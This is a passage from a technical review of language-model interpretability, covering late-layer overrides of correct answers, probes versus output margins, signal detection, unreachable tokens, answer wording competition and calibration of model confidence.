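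| GPT-J | False labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Without late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without late MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |

The late attention heads caused nearly all of the loss in accuracy. Part of it came from five heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. The researchers chose these heads using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. Removing them reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false labels by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely reduced it.

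Removing heads adds no information about the right label, so this is good causal evidence that a copy of a wrong label overrode the right one. But the effect was large only in some models. Without their late layers, GPT2-XL gained 2.7 points on prompts with false labels and GPT-NeoX gained 0.9, which is within the margin of error. A model that follows 40 consistent examples may also be doing the task those examples define, so the result does little to explain why a model would get a plain question wrong.

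Models that take both images and text show a related effect. Given a picture of a red car and a note saying the car is blue, a model will often answer "blue" when asked its color. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, collected 5,969 questions about images, each with one text that matches the image and one that contradicts it. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all five attempts with the matching text, to exclude failures to process the image correctly.

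At each layer they measured

log( P(answer from the image) / P(answer from the text) )

which is positive when the layer favours the image. When LLaVA-1.6-7B went on to give the misleading answer, this measure was on average positive in the early and middle layers and became negative in the late ones. The model had favoured "red" over "blue" and then switched.

Li and colleagues also looked at the layer where the probabilities change most abruptly. The shift there was towards the text's answer in 85% of the failures and towards the image's answer in 89% of the cases where the model resisted the misleading text. As with letter counting, part of this difference comes from how they sorted the cases. A failure is by definition a case that ends with the text's answer, so the probabilities will usually have shifted towards that answer at some point. The more informative finding is that the model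 initially favoured the image's answer in the failures. A positive ratio could mean little if both answers had tiny probabilities, but in many of the failures the middle layers gave one answer a high probability that it later lost.

### How often the right answer was ever ahead

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) studied simple factual questions, without misleading labels or captions, by wording each question in up to four ways. For example, Llama-2-7B-chat completed "The capital of Canada is the city of" with "Ottawa", but answered "Toronto" when asked the same thing as a question. Since one wording produced the right answer, the model must have stored the fact.

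Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the right answer ever ranked first at a layer before the output. It did about 78% of the time when the model answered correctly and 31% of the time when it didn't. In those failures, the late MLPs tended to lower the probability of the right answer. Late override may therefore explain some failures to recall a stored fact, but in more than two thirds of them the right answer never ranked first at an earlier layer. The researchers conclude that the model usually fails to extract the fact at all.

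Even the 31% may be too high if we count only what most people would call wrong answers. The researchers sorted about 200 errors by hand, and only about half named the wrong person, place or thing. The rest were evasive or irrelevant. For example, when asked for the mathematician Isaac Barrow's field, the model replied that it was "not clear from the provided biographical information". Such an answer can begin with a word like "not" simply because the model has started a different sentence.

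*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier work in which correct and incorrect predictions gained confidence in similar ways from layer to layer. However, Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on such confidence curves that told right answers from wrong ones with up to 88% accuracy. The curves for right and wrong answers may differ in only some tasks.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) gives evidence against later layers replacing correct answers in a model that answers questions about sound recordings. The model's wrong answers usually appear at about the same depth as its right ones, and later layers don't revise them.

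### What late layers normally do

Late layers do useful work on nearly every token, so cutting them off would not generally improve a model. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half matter about as much for the current token as those in the first. But what a second-half layer computes has little effect on the layers after it, and skipping it hardly affects the tokens that follow. From the middle of the network onwards, logit lens predictions also increasingly match the final output. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly adjusts next-token probabilities, using information that the first half has gathered. They based most of this on ten maths problems, with further checks on other models.

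An intermediate reading is therefore often provisional. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top predictions in early layers tend to be common words. These are statistical guesses, made before the model has taken in much of the context, and later layers replace most of them. Recalling facts and reasoning happen in later layers than simple tasks such as predicting "the" or "of". A common number like "2" that ranks first in an early layer may be one of these guesses, and will sometimes be correct by luck.

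A token can also rank first at a layer because the model needs it for a later step. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025), the result of an intermediate calculation was the top token at some layer in 64% of 4,401 arithmetic prompts. For 2 + 3 × 4, the intermediate result would be 12 and the answer 14. A later layer that replaces 12 with 14 is completing the calculation, but a researcher who looked only at the lens might think the model had changed its answer.

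Neighbouring layers routinely undo part of each other's changes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the directions of the vectors that layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families tested, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

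When Patrawala and colleagues doubled what one layer added, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the second layer was responding to the first. It cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others. They suggest that one layer adds several possibilities and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this explanation. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the network, so it can't explain what happens in the last MLP. But because of it, something visible at one middle layer may be gone at the next even when the model is working normally.

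### A component that writes against the right answer

The best-understood example of a model component suppressing an answer that earlier layers predicted is also useful on the whole. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied a late attention head in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's output remained.

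The same head makes predictions worse when the repeated word is correct. In the text "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary gave some milk to", the next word should be "John", which has already appeared, so the head lowers its logit. Earlier researchers who tested only sentences like this one had found heads that consistently pushed models toward the wrong answer, and couldn't explain why a model would have them. The head improves predictions across ordinary text, so a component that suppresses correct answers on one task may still be worth keeping.

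Copy suppression also makes ablation harder to interpret. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score for "John" and a later head subtracts 1 in response. If a researcher removes the first head, the second has nothing to suppress and subtracts nothing, so the score falls by only 2 points. The first head then looks less important than it is. McDougall and colleagues found that this mechanism accounted for 39% of the compensation they saw after removing the heads that copy the right name.

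### Telling an override from a correction

Suppose that on 100 questions, late layers replace a right answer with a wrong one 5 times and a wrong answer with a right one 20 times. Always reading the answer from an earlier layer would gain 5 correct answers and lose 20. A detector that restored the earlier answer in 4 of the 5 harmful cases and 2 of the 20 helpful ones would gain 2 correct answers overall. If it restored the earlier answer in 5 of the helpful cases instead of 2, it would lose 1 overall.

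Li and colleagues built a detector of this kind for their image models. It needs no information about the right answer. It finds the layer after which the probabilities change most, takes the top answer there, and computes two numbers. D is the probability of that answer at that layer, and ρ is the fraction of this probability that remains at the end, with a maximum of 1. The strength of the correction is

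λ = D × (1 − ρ)

and the new logits are a mixture of the two layers:

new logits = (1 − λ) × final logits + λ × earlier logits

Suppose "red" and "blue" are the only candidates, and "red" falls from 80% at the earlier layer to 20% at the end. Then D is 0.8, ρ is 0.25 and λ is 0.6. The margin of "red" over "blue" falls from +1.39 to −1.39, so the mixture gives +0.28, which puts "red" ahead with 57%. If "red" had kept its 80%, λ would have been 0 and the output would have stayed the same.

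With greedy decoding, this raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on misleading texts from 42.4% to 49.5%, and the stronger Qwen3-VL's from 75.6% to 77.4%. Using one fixed layer for every question gave LLaVA-1.6 only 45.9%. Results also improved on an ordinary test where the question is whether an object is in a picture. Less selective methods were unreliable. DeCo, which also mixes in predictions from earlier layers, lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on the misleading texts from 65.6% to 63.8%. DoLa, which emphasises what changes between early and late layers, lowered InstructBLIP's from 39.6% to 32.7%.

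Even the selective method left LLaVA-1.6 wrong about half the time, so most of the model's errors either weren't overrides or were overrides the method couldn't repair. The method can also undo a good correction. If a middle layer gives "Sydney" 80% and late layers rightly replace it with "Canberra", D is high and ρ is low, so the method pushes the answer back towards "Sydney". It works on these image questions because confident middle-layer answers to them are usually right. Anyone applying it to factual questions would first have to check that the same is true there.

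### Which intervention would prove an override

A lens can show that the right answer was ahead at an earlier layer, but an intervention is needed to show that a particular component displaced it. As with the blocked model, the intervention must not supply the right answer itself. For the letter-counting models, a suitable experiment would change only the output of the last MLP, on words that the model gets wrong. Only normalisation and the output projection follow this MLP, so no later component can compensate for the change.

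There are two ways to remove its effect. Setting the output to zero removes everything it adds, including any push that is the same for every word. Doing so may also put the stream in a state the model never normally reaches, as Halawi and colleagues acknowledge about their experiments. Replacing the output with its average over many counting prompts avoids most of that problem and removes only what is specific to the word. Comparing the two would help separate the four causes. The table gives the ideal results for the number of p's in "grape", "apple" and "pepper", where the right answers are 1, 2 and 3.

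| What happened to the right count | Last MLP set to zero | Last MLP replaced by its average |
|---|---|---|
| Lost on the way | Answers don't follow the word | Answers don't follow the word |
| Outweighed by a fixed preference for "1" | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Written against | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Never computed; "2" was a passing guess | 2, 2, 2 | The same number for every word |

The experiment needs several words with different counts, because with "apple" alone, removing the MLP would produce the right answer "2" even if "2" was only a guess. It should also include words that the model already gets right, since a change that corrects "apple" but makes the model wrong on "grape" may only have replaced one fixed preference with another.

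## How an answer is lost between the last layer and the printed word

Even if no late layer displaces the right answer, it can still be lost when the output projection turns the hidden state into logits, when a decoding rule picks the words, or when someone tries to extract it from the text.

### Why the last steps can't add information

Take a model that judges whether a statement is true and may reply only "yes" or "no". Its computation ends in a chain:

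final hidden state → margin of "yes" over "no" → printed answer

The margin is m = u · h, where h is the final hidden state after normalisation and u is the output vector for "yes" minus the one for "no". Under greedy decoding, the model prints "yes" if m is above zero and "no" if it is below.

The hidden state determines the margin, and the margin determines the answer. So the hidden state contains at least as much information about the truth as the margin does, and the margin at least as much as the printed answer. This also holds with random sampling, because the randomness is independent of whether the statement is true.

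Each step can discard information, though. The first reduces the hidden state's hundreds or thousands of numbers to a single margin, so a difference between true and false statements that is perpendicular to u doesn't affect the margin. The printed answer then keeps only the margin's sign, so margins of 0.1 and 9 both become "yes".

This limit applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning makes further passes, which can compute something the first hidden state didn't contain.

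The loss at the second step can be total, as these invented margins show:

| Statement | Margin | Answer with cut-off 0 | Answer with cut-off 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 6.4 | Yes | Yes |
| True | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| True | 5.6 | Yes | Yes |
| False | 4.3 | Yes | No |
| False | 4.0 | Yes | No |
| False | 3.7 | Yes | No |

Every true statement has a higher margin than every false one, so the AUC is 1, but the model outputs "yes" for all six and gets half of them right. Moving the cut-off to 5, or equivalently subtracting 5 from the logit of "yes", corrects all the errors. Repeated sampling would hardly reveal the difference, because at a temperature of 1 the model would output "no" about once in 400 tries at a margin of 6 and once in 56 at a margin of 4.

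Psychologists separate these two aspects of a judgement in signal detection theory. Sensitivity, d′, is how well a judge tells two kinds of item apart, and the criterion, c, is where the judge puts the cut-off. If the judge accepts a share H of the true statements and a share F of the false ones, then, in the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

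The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If half the statements are true, a judge who accepts 84% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, and is right 84% of the time. A judge who accepts 97.7% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones has the same d′ but a c of −1, and is right only 74% of the time.

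If a model accepts everything, its hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) are both 100% and their z-scores are infinite, so its sensitivity can't be calculated from its answers. The AUC of its margins still measures sensitivity, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that the AUC doesn't require bell-shaped distributions.

### A model that always says yes

Villuri and colleagues found a real model that behaves much like the one in the table. They gave Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises with a proposed conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually a negation. The model answered "YES" to all of them, and to another 503 invalid conclusions that a program generated by fixed rules.

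The margins distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones far better than the answers did, with an AUC of 0.887, even though every margin was positive and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. A probe on a middle layer reached an AUC of 0.964. The problems came from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure absent from its training data.

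They then fitted a single number, the cut-off, on 29 structures and tested it on the 30th, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid, which a user with one question doesn't know. The cut-off also depended on the prompt. With one fitted for a different wording, accuracy was between 63% and 83%.

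Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted cut-off:

| Qwen3-0.6B | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in standard deviations above zero | 4.64 | 0.01 |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 52% |
| AUC of the margins | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples hardly changed the AUC, so they mainly moved the margins to either side of zero rather than teaching the model how to judge a conclusion. They also changed some individual judgements, since the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90%, more than any cut-off achieved, which fits the idea that reasoning adds computation.

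The pattern held in other models. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different wordings, answer words and option orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a model whose margins are all positive must score 50% on a balanced test. More informatively, the AUC varied much less than accuracy, so wording mostly affected the cut-off.

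It is less certain how much of this counts as knowing that a conclusion follows. With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, because many invalid conclusions sound implausible even alone. The premises mattered most when the two versions used the same words in different roles, where the probe's AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The margin may also have partly reflected plausibility.

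### Three diagnoses and a maze

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and a probe to distinguish three explanations:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of a probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different cut-off |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | More computation or training |

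"Absent" means only that a linear probe finds nothing. The model might still encode the information in a form that such a probe can't detect.

They tested the scheme on a task where plausibility can't help. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to classify a proposed final position as right or wrong. Each wrong position is the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone doesn't show whether the answer is right, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5.

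Qwen3-0.6B again answered "YES" to every question. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The shorter paths fit none of the three diagnoses neatly. The probe was 0.204 above chance and the margin only 0.087, so more than half of what the probe detected was missing from the margin. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the logits already contain most "hidden knowledge", which is true of their logic task but not of these mazes. The longer paths show that the method can give a negative result, but neither task provides a clear case of a verdict that the margin misses completely.

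### Missing answer words and swapped letters

Larger Qwen3 models didn't have the problem with the cut-off, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost answers in another way.

| Logic task | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only "YES" and "NO" compete | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
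| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In free text, the largest model scored lower than the one half its size because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO", and the researchers counted these as wrong. It got 93.7% of the others right. The margin was available in all 1,200 cases, so the lower score reflects a failure to follow the required format, not worse judgement.

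Changing the answer words produced a stranger failure. When the prompt told models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. The model distinguished the two very well but attached the wrong letter to each. Reversing every answer would correct this, but changing the cut-off would not.

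Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, argues that reversals also happen with ordinary answer words. He argues that a misplaced cut-off can't explain them, because it shifts the preference for every item by the same amount and so doesn't change their order. He tested six models before and after post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, by asking them whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Many models gave nearly all texts the same answer, which a misplaced cut-off could explain, but some also ranked the texts backwards. On short chat messages, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.36 before post-training and −0.81 after, although probes separated human messages from AI ones well in every model.

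The chat messages are weak evidence that a model can represent the right answer internally but output a wrong one. A classifier that used only word frequencies, with no language model, did about as well as the probes. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper articles tended to rank human chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones. The same feature can indicate AI writing in one kind of text and human writing in another, and the probes learned from labels which it indicated in each. The models had no such labels and may have relied on the wrong features. For instance, they treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, but the AI messages in this collection used more verbs. Adding sixteen labelled examples to the prompt raised d′ in most cases.

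Laubrock's second task avoids this problem because it asks whether statements, some of them negated, are true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but before post-training several models didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected this, whereas on the authorship task it had lowered d′ by an average of 0.34.

The logic task supports a narrower claim than "models know more than they say". It used artificial English problems with yes-or-no answers and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The offset was smaller in larger models, so it may be absent in models much larger than these. A misplaced cut-off also can't explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues reported, because K depends only on the order of the candidates.

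### Separate directions for the right option and the chosen one

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, by Park, Pyun and Jo, locates the loss earlier in the process. They trained two linear probes on the same hidden states. The *knowledge probe* predicts which option is correct, and the *prediction probe* predicts which option the model will choose. If the model always chose the option its hidden states indicate is correct, the two probes would give similar scores.

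Each probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream. The two directions were on average 60 to 80 degrees apart in the middle layers and nearly 90 in the late layers, which is about the same as for random directions. Park and colleagues therefore think that the network processes the right option and the chosen one along different pathways.

To bring the two together, they change the hidden state just enough for the prediction probe to give the scores that the knowledge probe gave. Leaving out the probes' constant terms, the new state is

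h′ = h + P (PᵀP)⁻¹ (Kᵀh − Pᵀh)

where K and P contain the weights of the knowledge and prediction probes. The last bracket is the difference between their scores, and the part before it converts that difference into the smallest change in h that removes it. If the knowledge probe scores "Canberra" at 2 and "Sydney" at −1, and the prediction probe scores them at −1 and 2, the prediction probe will give 2 and −1 after the change. Later layers then continue from the new state. In their experiments, the researchers could also amplify the knowledge probe's scores.

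The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for changes to six layers, on the benchmarks with a large gap.

| Questions | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe | Model after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences (MMLU) | 74.0% | 73.4% | – |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 85.0% | 85.2% | – |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
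| Age stereotypes (BBQ) | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |

The probe had a large advantage on tests of misconceptions and stereotypes, where the benchmark's own conventions matter more, but almost none on tests of ordinary knowledge. In about half of the BBQ questions, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose such options much too rarely. A probe trained on BBQ's answers can learn that this option is often right, which may be a fact about the test that Llama never had.

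The success of the realignment shows that later layers can act on an inserted judgement, but not that the model knew the answers, because the judgement comes from a probe trained on an answer key. Realignment also slightly improved accuracy on questions without answer options, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%.

Angles are a poor measure of how much information gets through, so Park and colleagues' result does not necessarily contradict Villuri and colleagues' finding that the output direction was nearly as good as the best probe. In Villuri and colleagues' 4B model, the output direction was about 75 degrees from the line between the average valid and average invalid states, yet it separated the two groups as well as the probe's direction did. A direction can be at a large angle to that line and still separate the groups if the states within each group vary little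 along that direction.

Villuri and colleagues compared the probe with the margin, while Park and colleagues compared it mainly with the option the model finally chose, which any bias can affect. In multiple choice, the equivalent of a fitted cut-off is a correction for each option letter, plus one for answers such as "undetermined". If these few corrections closed most of the gap on BBQ, the gap would be another case of miscalibration; otherwise, the case for separate directions would be stronger. Park and colleagues compared their method with another way of steering hidden states and with DoLa, but neither comparison tests this.

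Both results can therefore hold for their own tasks. A yes-or-no answer depends on one margin, while a choice among four options depends on several margins and on linking each letter to its content. That would fit the larger gain from using hidden states on multiple-choice questions in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, although on the task with identifiers the output score was already close to perfect, so there was little room for a gain.

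### Tokens that can never score highest

The output projection can also make it impossible for a particular token to win. Each token has an output vector w, and its logit is w · h. Imagine the output vectors as points in space, with a skin stretched tightly around them. The skin and everything inside it form the *convex hull*. If a token's vector w₀ lies inside the hull of the others, it is a weighted average of them:

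w₀ = a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ

where the weights aᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. For any hidden state h, the logit of that token is then

w₀ · h = a₁(w₁ · h) + … + aₙ(wₙ · h)

When the answer token's logit is always a weighted average of other tokens' logits, it can't be larger than the largest of them. Some other token therefore scores at least as high, whatever the layers compute.

For example, suppose three tokens lie in two dimensions, with A at (2, 0), B at (0, 2) and C at (1, 1), halfway between A and B.

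| Hidden state | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (−1, −3) | −2 | −6 | −4 |

C can tie but never win, even when the hidden state points in the same direction as its vector. If that vector were (1.5, 1.5), beyond the line between A and B, C would win in the third row with a logit of 6. Random sampling can still print C because its probability isn't zero, but greedy decoding can print it only in a tie.

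Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved the result and looked for such words in small language models with older designs. Using an approximate test, they found 6,155 in a 50-dimensional model and 2,064 in a 200-dimensional version. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test and found no such tokens in seven widely used language models, including GPT-2. They did find some in 13 of 143 translation models, nearly all of them odd fragments of text. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used Grivas and colleagues' code on two more transformers and found none.

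A large vocabulary doesn't force any token into this position. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough in principle to give the right next token the highest probability, however many tokens there are. For example, if all the token vectors lay on a circle, each token would have the highest probability when the hidden state pointed at its vector. Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow output layer harms the model during training, by suppressing 95% to 99% of the signal that should correct the earlier layers.

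A few strange tokens may still be affected. *explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* tried 3 million random hidden states with GPT-J's output vectors, and 510 of the 50,257 tokens never scored highest. These included " SolidGoldMagikarp", which GPT models have trouble repeating, but also most single letters, digits and punctuation marks. GPT-J can certainly print those, so never scoring highest in this test doesn't prove that a token can't be printed. *a mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* distinguishes "unspeakable" tokens, which can never score highest, from "hard-to-speak" ones, which can, but not when the hidden state points directly at them. Its author later reported a bug and now expects fewer unspeakable tokens. None of this is likely to explain why a model fails to name a well-known city.

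### One answer, several wordings

A right answer can also lose because the model divides its probability among several ways of putting it. Suppose a model's replies to the question about Australia's capital have these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 35% |
| "Canberra" | 30% |
| "It's Canberra" | 20% |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 15% |

The model assigns 65% of its probability to replies that name the right city, Canberra, but greedy decoding prints "Sydney" because that reply has the most likely first word. Sampling many replies and grouping them by meaning would recover "Canberra".

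*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed how this distorts multiple-choice tests that score each option by its probability. In one example, the model must choose whether a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. It may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and so little to "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" scores highest of the four. GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but chose "Canada" when the right option was written "U.S. of A."

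Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.1% after the question and 0.001% after the neutral phrase, a ratio of 100. If "puddle" has 0.5% and 0.05%, its ratio is only 10, so the method chooses "whirlpool bath". Like KaRR, the method can favour an answer that the model would almost never give. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on one science test from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on another from 73.5% to 63.3%.

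*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple check for when alternative wordings can't have changed which option ranks first. For example, if the most probable option has 40%, the next has 25%, and all strings outside the list have 10% between them, the first option would stay ahead even if the whole 10% belonged to other wordings of the second, which would then reach only 35%.

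Labeling the options with letters avoids competition between wordings, but the model then has to match each letter to its option. The 4B model went wrong at this step when it had to reply "A" or "B".

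## Confidence and honesty as separate questions

A user sees only the model's words, not the margin behind them, and has to decide how far to trust them. Besides whether the answer is correct and whether the model knows it, it matters whether the model is confident and whether its reply matches what it holds true. Here, a model "holds true" the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours another. In each row of this table, the entry in bold differs from the other three.

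| Reply about Australia's capital | Correct? | Known? | Confident? | States what it holds true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives three cities equal probability and happens to print "Canberra" | **Yes** | No | No | No, it holds none of them true |
| The lucky model replies "Canberra" | Yes | **No**, if knowledge excludes luck | Yes | Yes |
| A model has the fact stored but is unsure, and replies "Canberra, I think" | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
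| A model learned a false fact from a few poor sources and replies "Sydney, but I'm not sure" | No | No | No | **Yes** |

A model can also know the answer, be confident in it and still give a different one, for instance because a tourism company has told it to promote Sydney.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated if 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are right. If instead only 70 of the first group are right, the model is overconfident by 20 points on half its answers and well calibrated on the rest, so its average calibration error is 10 points.

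A model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers. If it gives each option in a four-choice test a probability of 25% and picks at random, it will be right a quarter of the time, so its calibration error is zero. However, its confidence has an AUC of only 0.5.

A model can be guessing even when its confidence is high and well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) credits Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number (a product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. Since 74 of the 100 numbers are composite, a model that picks one of the 100 at random and is 74% confident in its answer is perfectly calibrated. Conversely, Radford's examinee thought he was guessing but got a good number of dates right.

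### Can models judge their own answers?

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found good calibration in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, as long as the prompt listed the answer options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

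They also had models answer open questions and then rate their own answers with P(True), which Gekhman and colleagues later used as an external measure. Without examples in the prompt, the estimates were usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, the estimates were reasonably well calibrated, and answers that a model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

A second score, P(IK) (for "I know"), uses only the question. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. The table gives the AUC for how well the largest model's predictions separated questions it usually got right from the rest.

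| Tested on | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Some of the ability carried over to new tasks, but the model's estimates on them were often poorly calibrated. For example, after training on trivia alone, the model gave low estimates for nearly every question about the last word of a passage.

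P(IK) predicts success, which may depend mostly on how hard the question is. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text. Model A's average estimate was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. The estimates therefore contained only a little information specific to each model, which agrees with what Ashuach and colleagues found with probes in 2026.

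Most of these results come from models that had only learned to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained further as assistants were badly calibrated, though setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

### Confident errors about stored facts

If models were unsure whenever they failed to recall a fact, users could distrust unsure answers. In *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether that works. They used the six-answer test from Simhi's 2024 study to find questions that Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B could answer, then asked those questions again after other text, such as an instruction to be accurate, a hesitant user's request for help, or a story about a weak student taking a test. The models got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong.

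To see how confident the models were in these errors, they used three measures:

- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's
- *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups

The cut-off for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from errors. On average, between 9% and 43% of the errors were on the confident side, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For example, if a change of prompt makes a model give wrong answers about 8% of the facts it knows, and a quarter of those errors are confident, the model will be confidently wrong about 2% of those facts.

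The same questions tended to produce confident errors under different prompts, which suggests that these errors weren't just noise, even though almost any cut-off leaves some errors on the wrong side. On one of the two question sets, the confident errors from two kinds of prompt overlapped by 13% to 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9B version. Instruction training made Mistral more confident in its errors. About 20% of the original model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's had at least 0.9.

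Methods that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. This is partly true by definition, because a detector that looks for low confidence will usually miss errors selected for high confidence. Probes on hidden states did nearly as well on confident errors as on others, and a probe trained on extra examples of confident errors did best, though it still missed many. All the errors came from prompts changed to provoke them, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

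### Hedging and abstaining

Most users can't see a model's probabilities or hidden states, so they have to rely on its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open-weight models and found that 75.3% of their wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Half the questions deliberately left out something essential. Among wrong answers to the complete questions, 78% had no hedge, so the omissions don't explain the result.

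Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but the models hedged so rarely that wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the raters didn't count words like "likely" as hedges. Only 2% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely".

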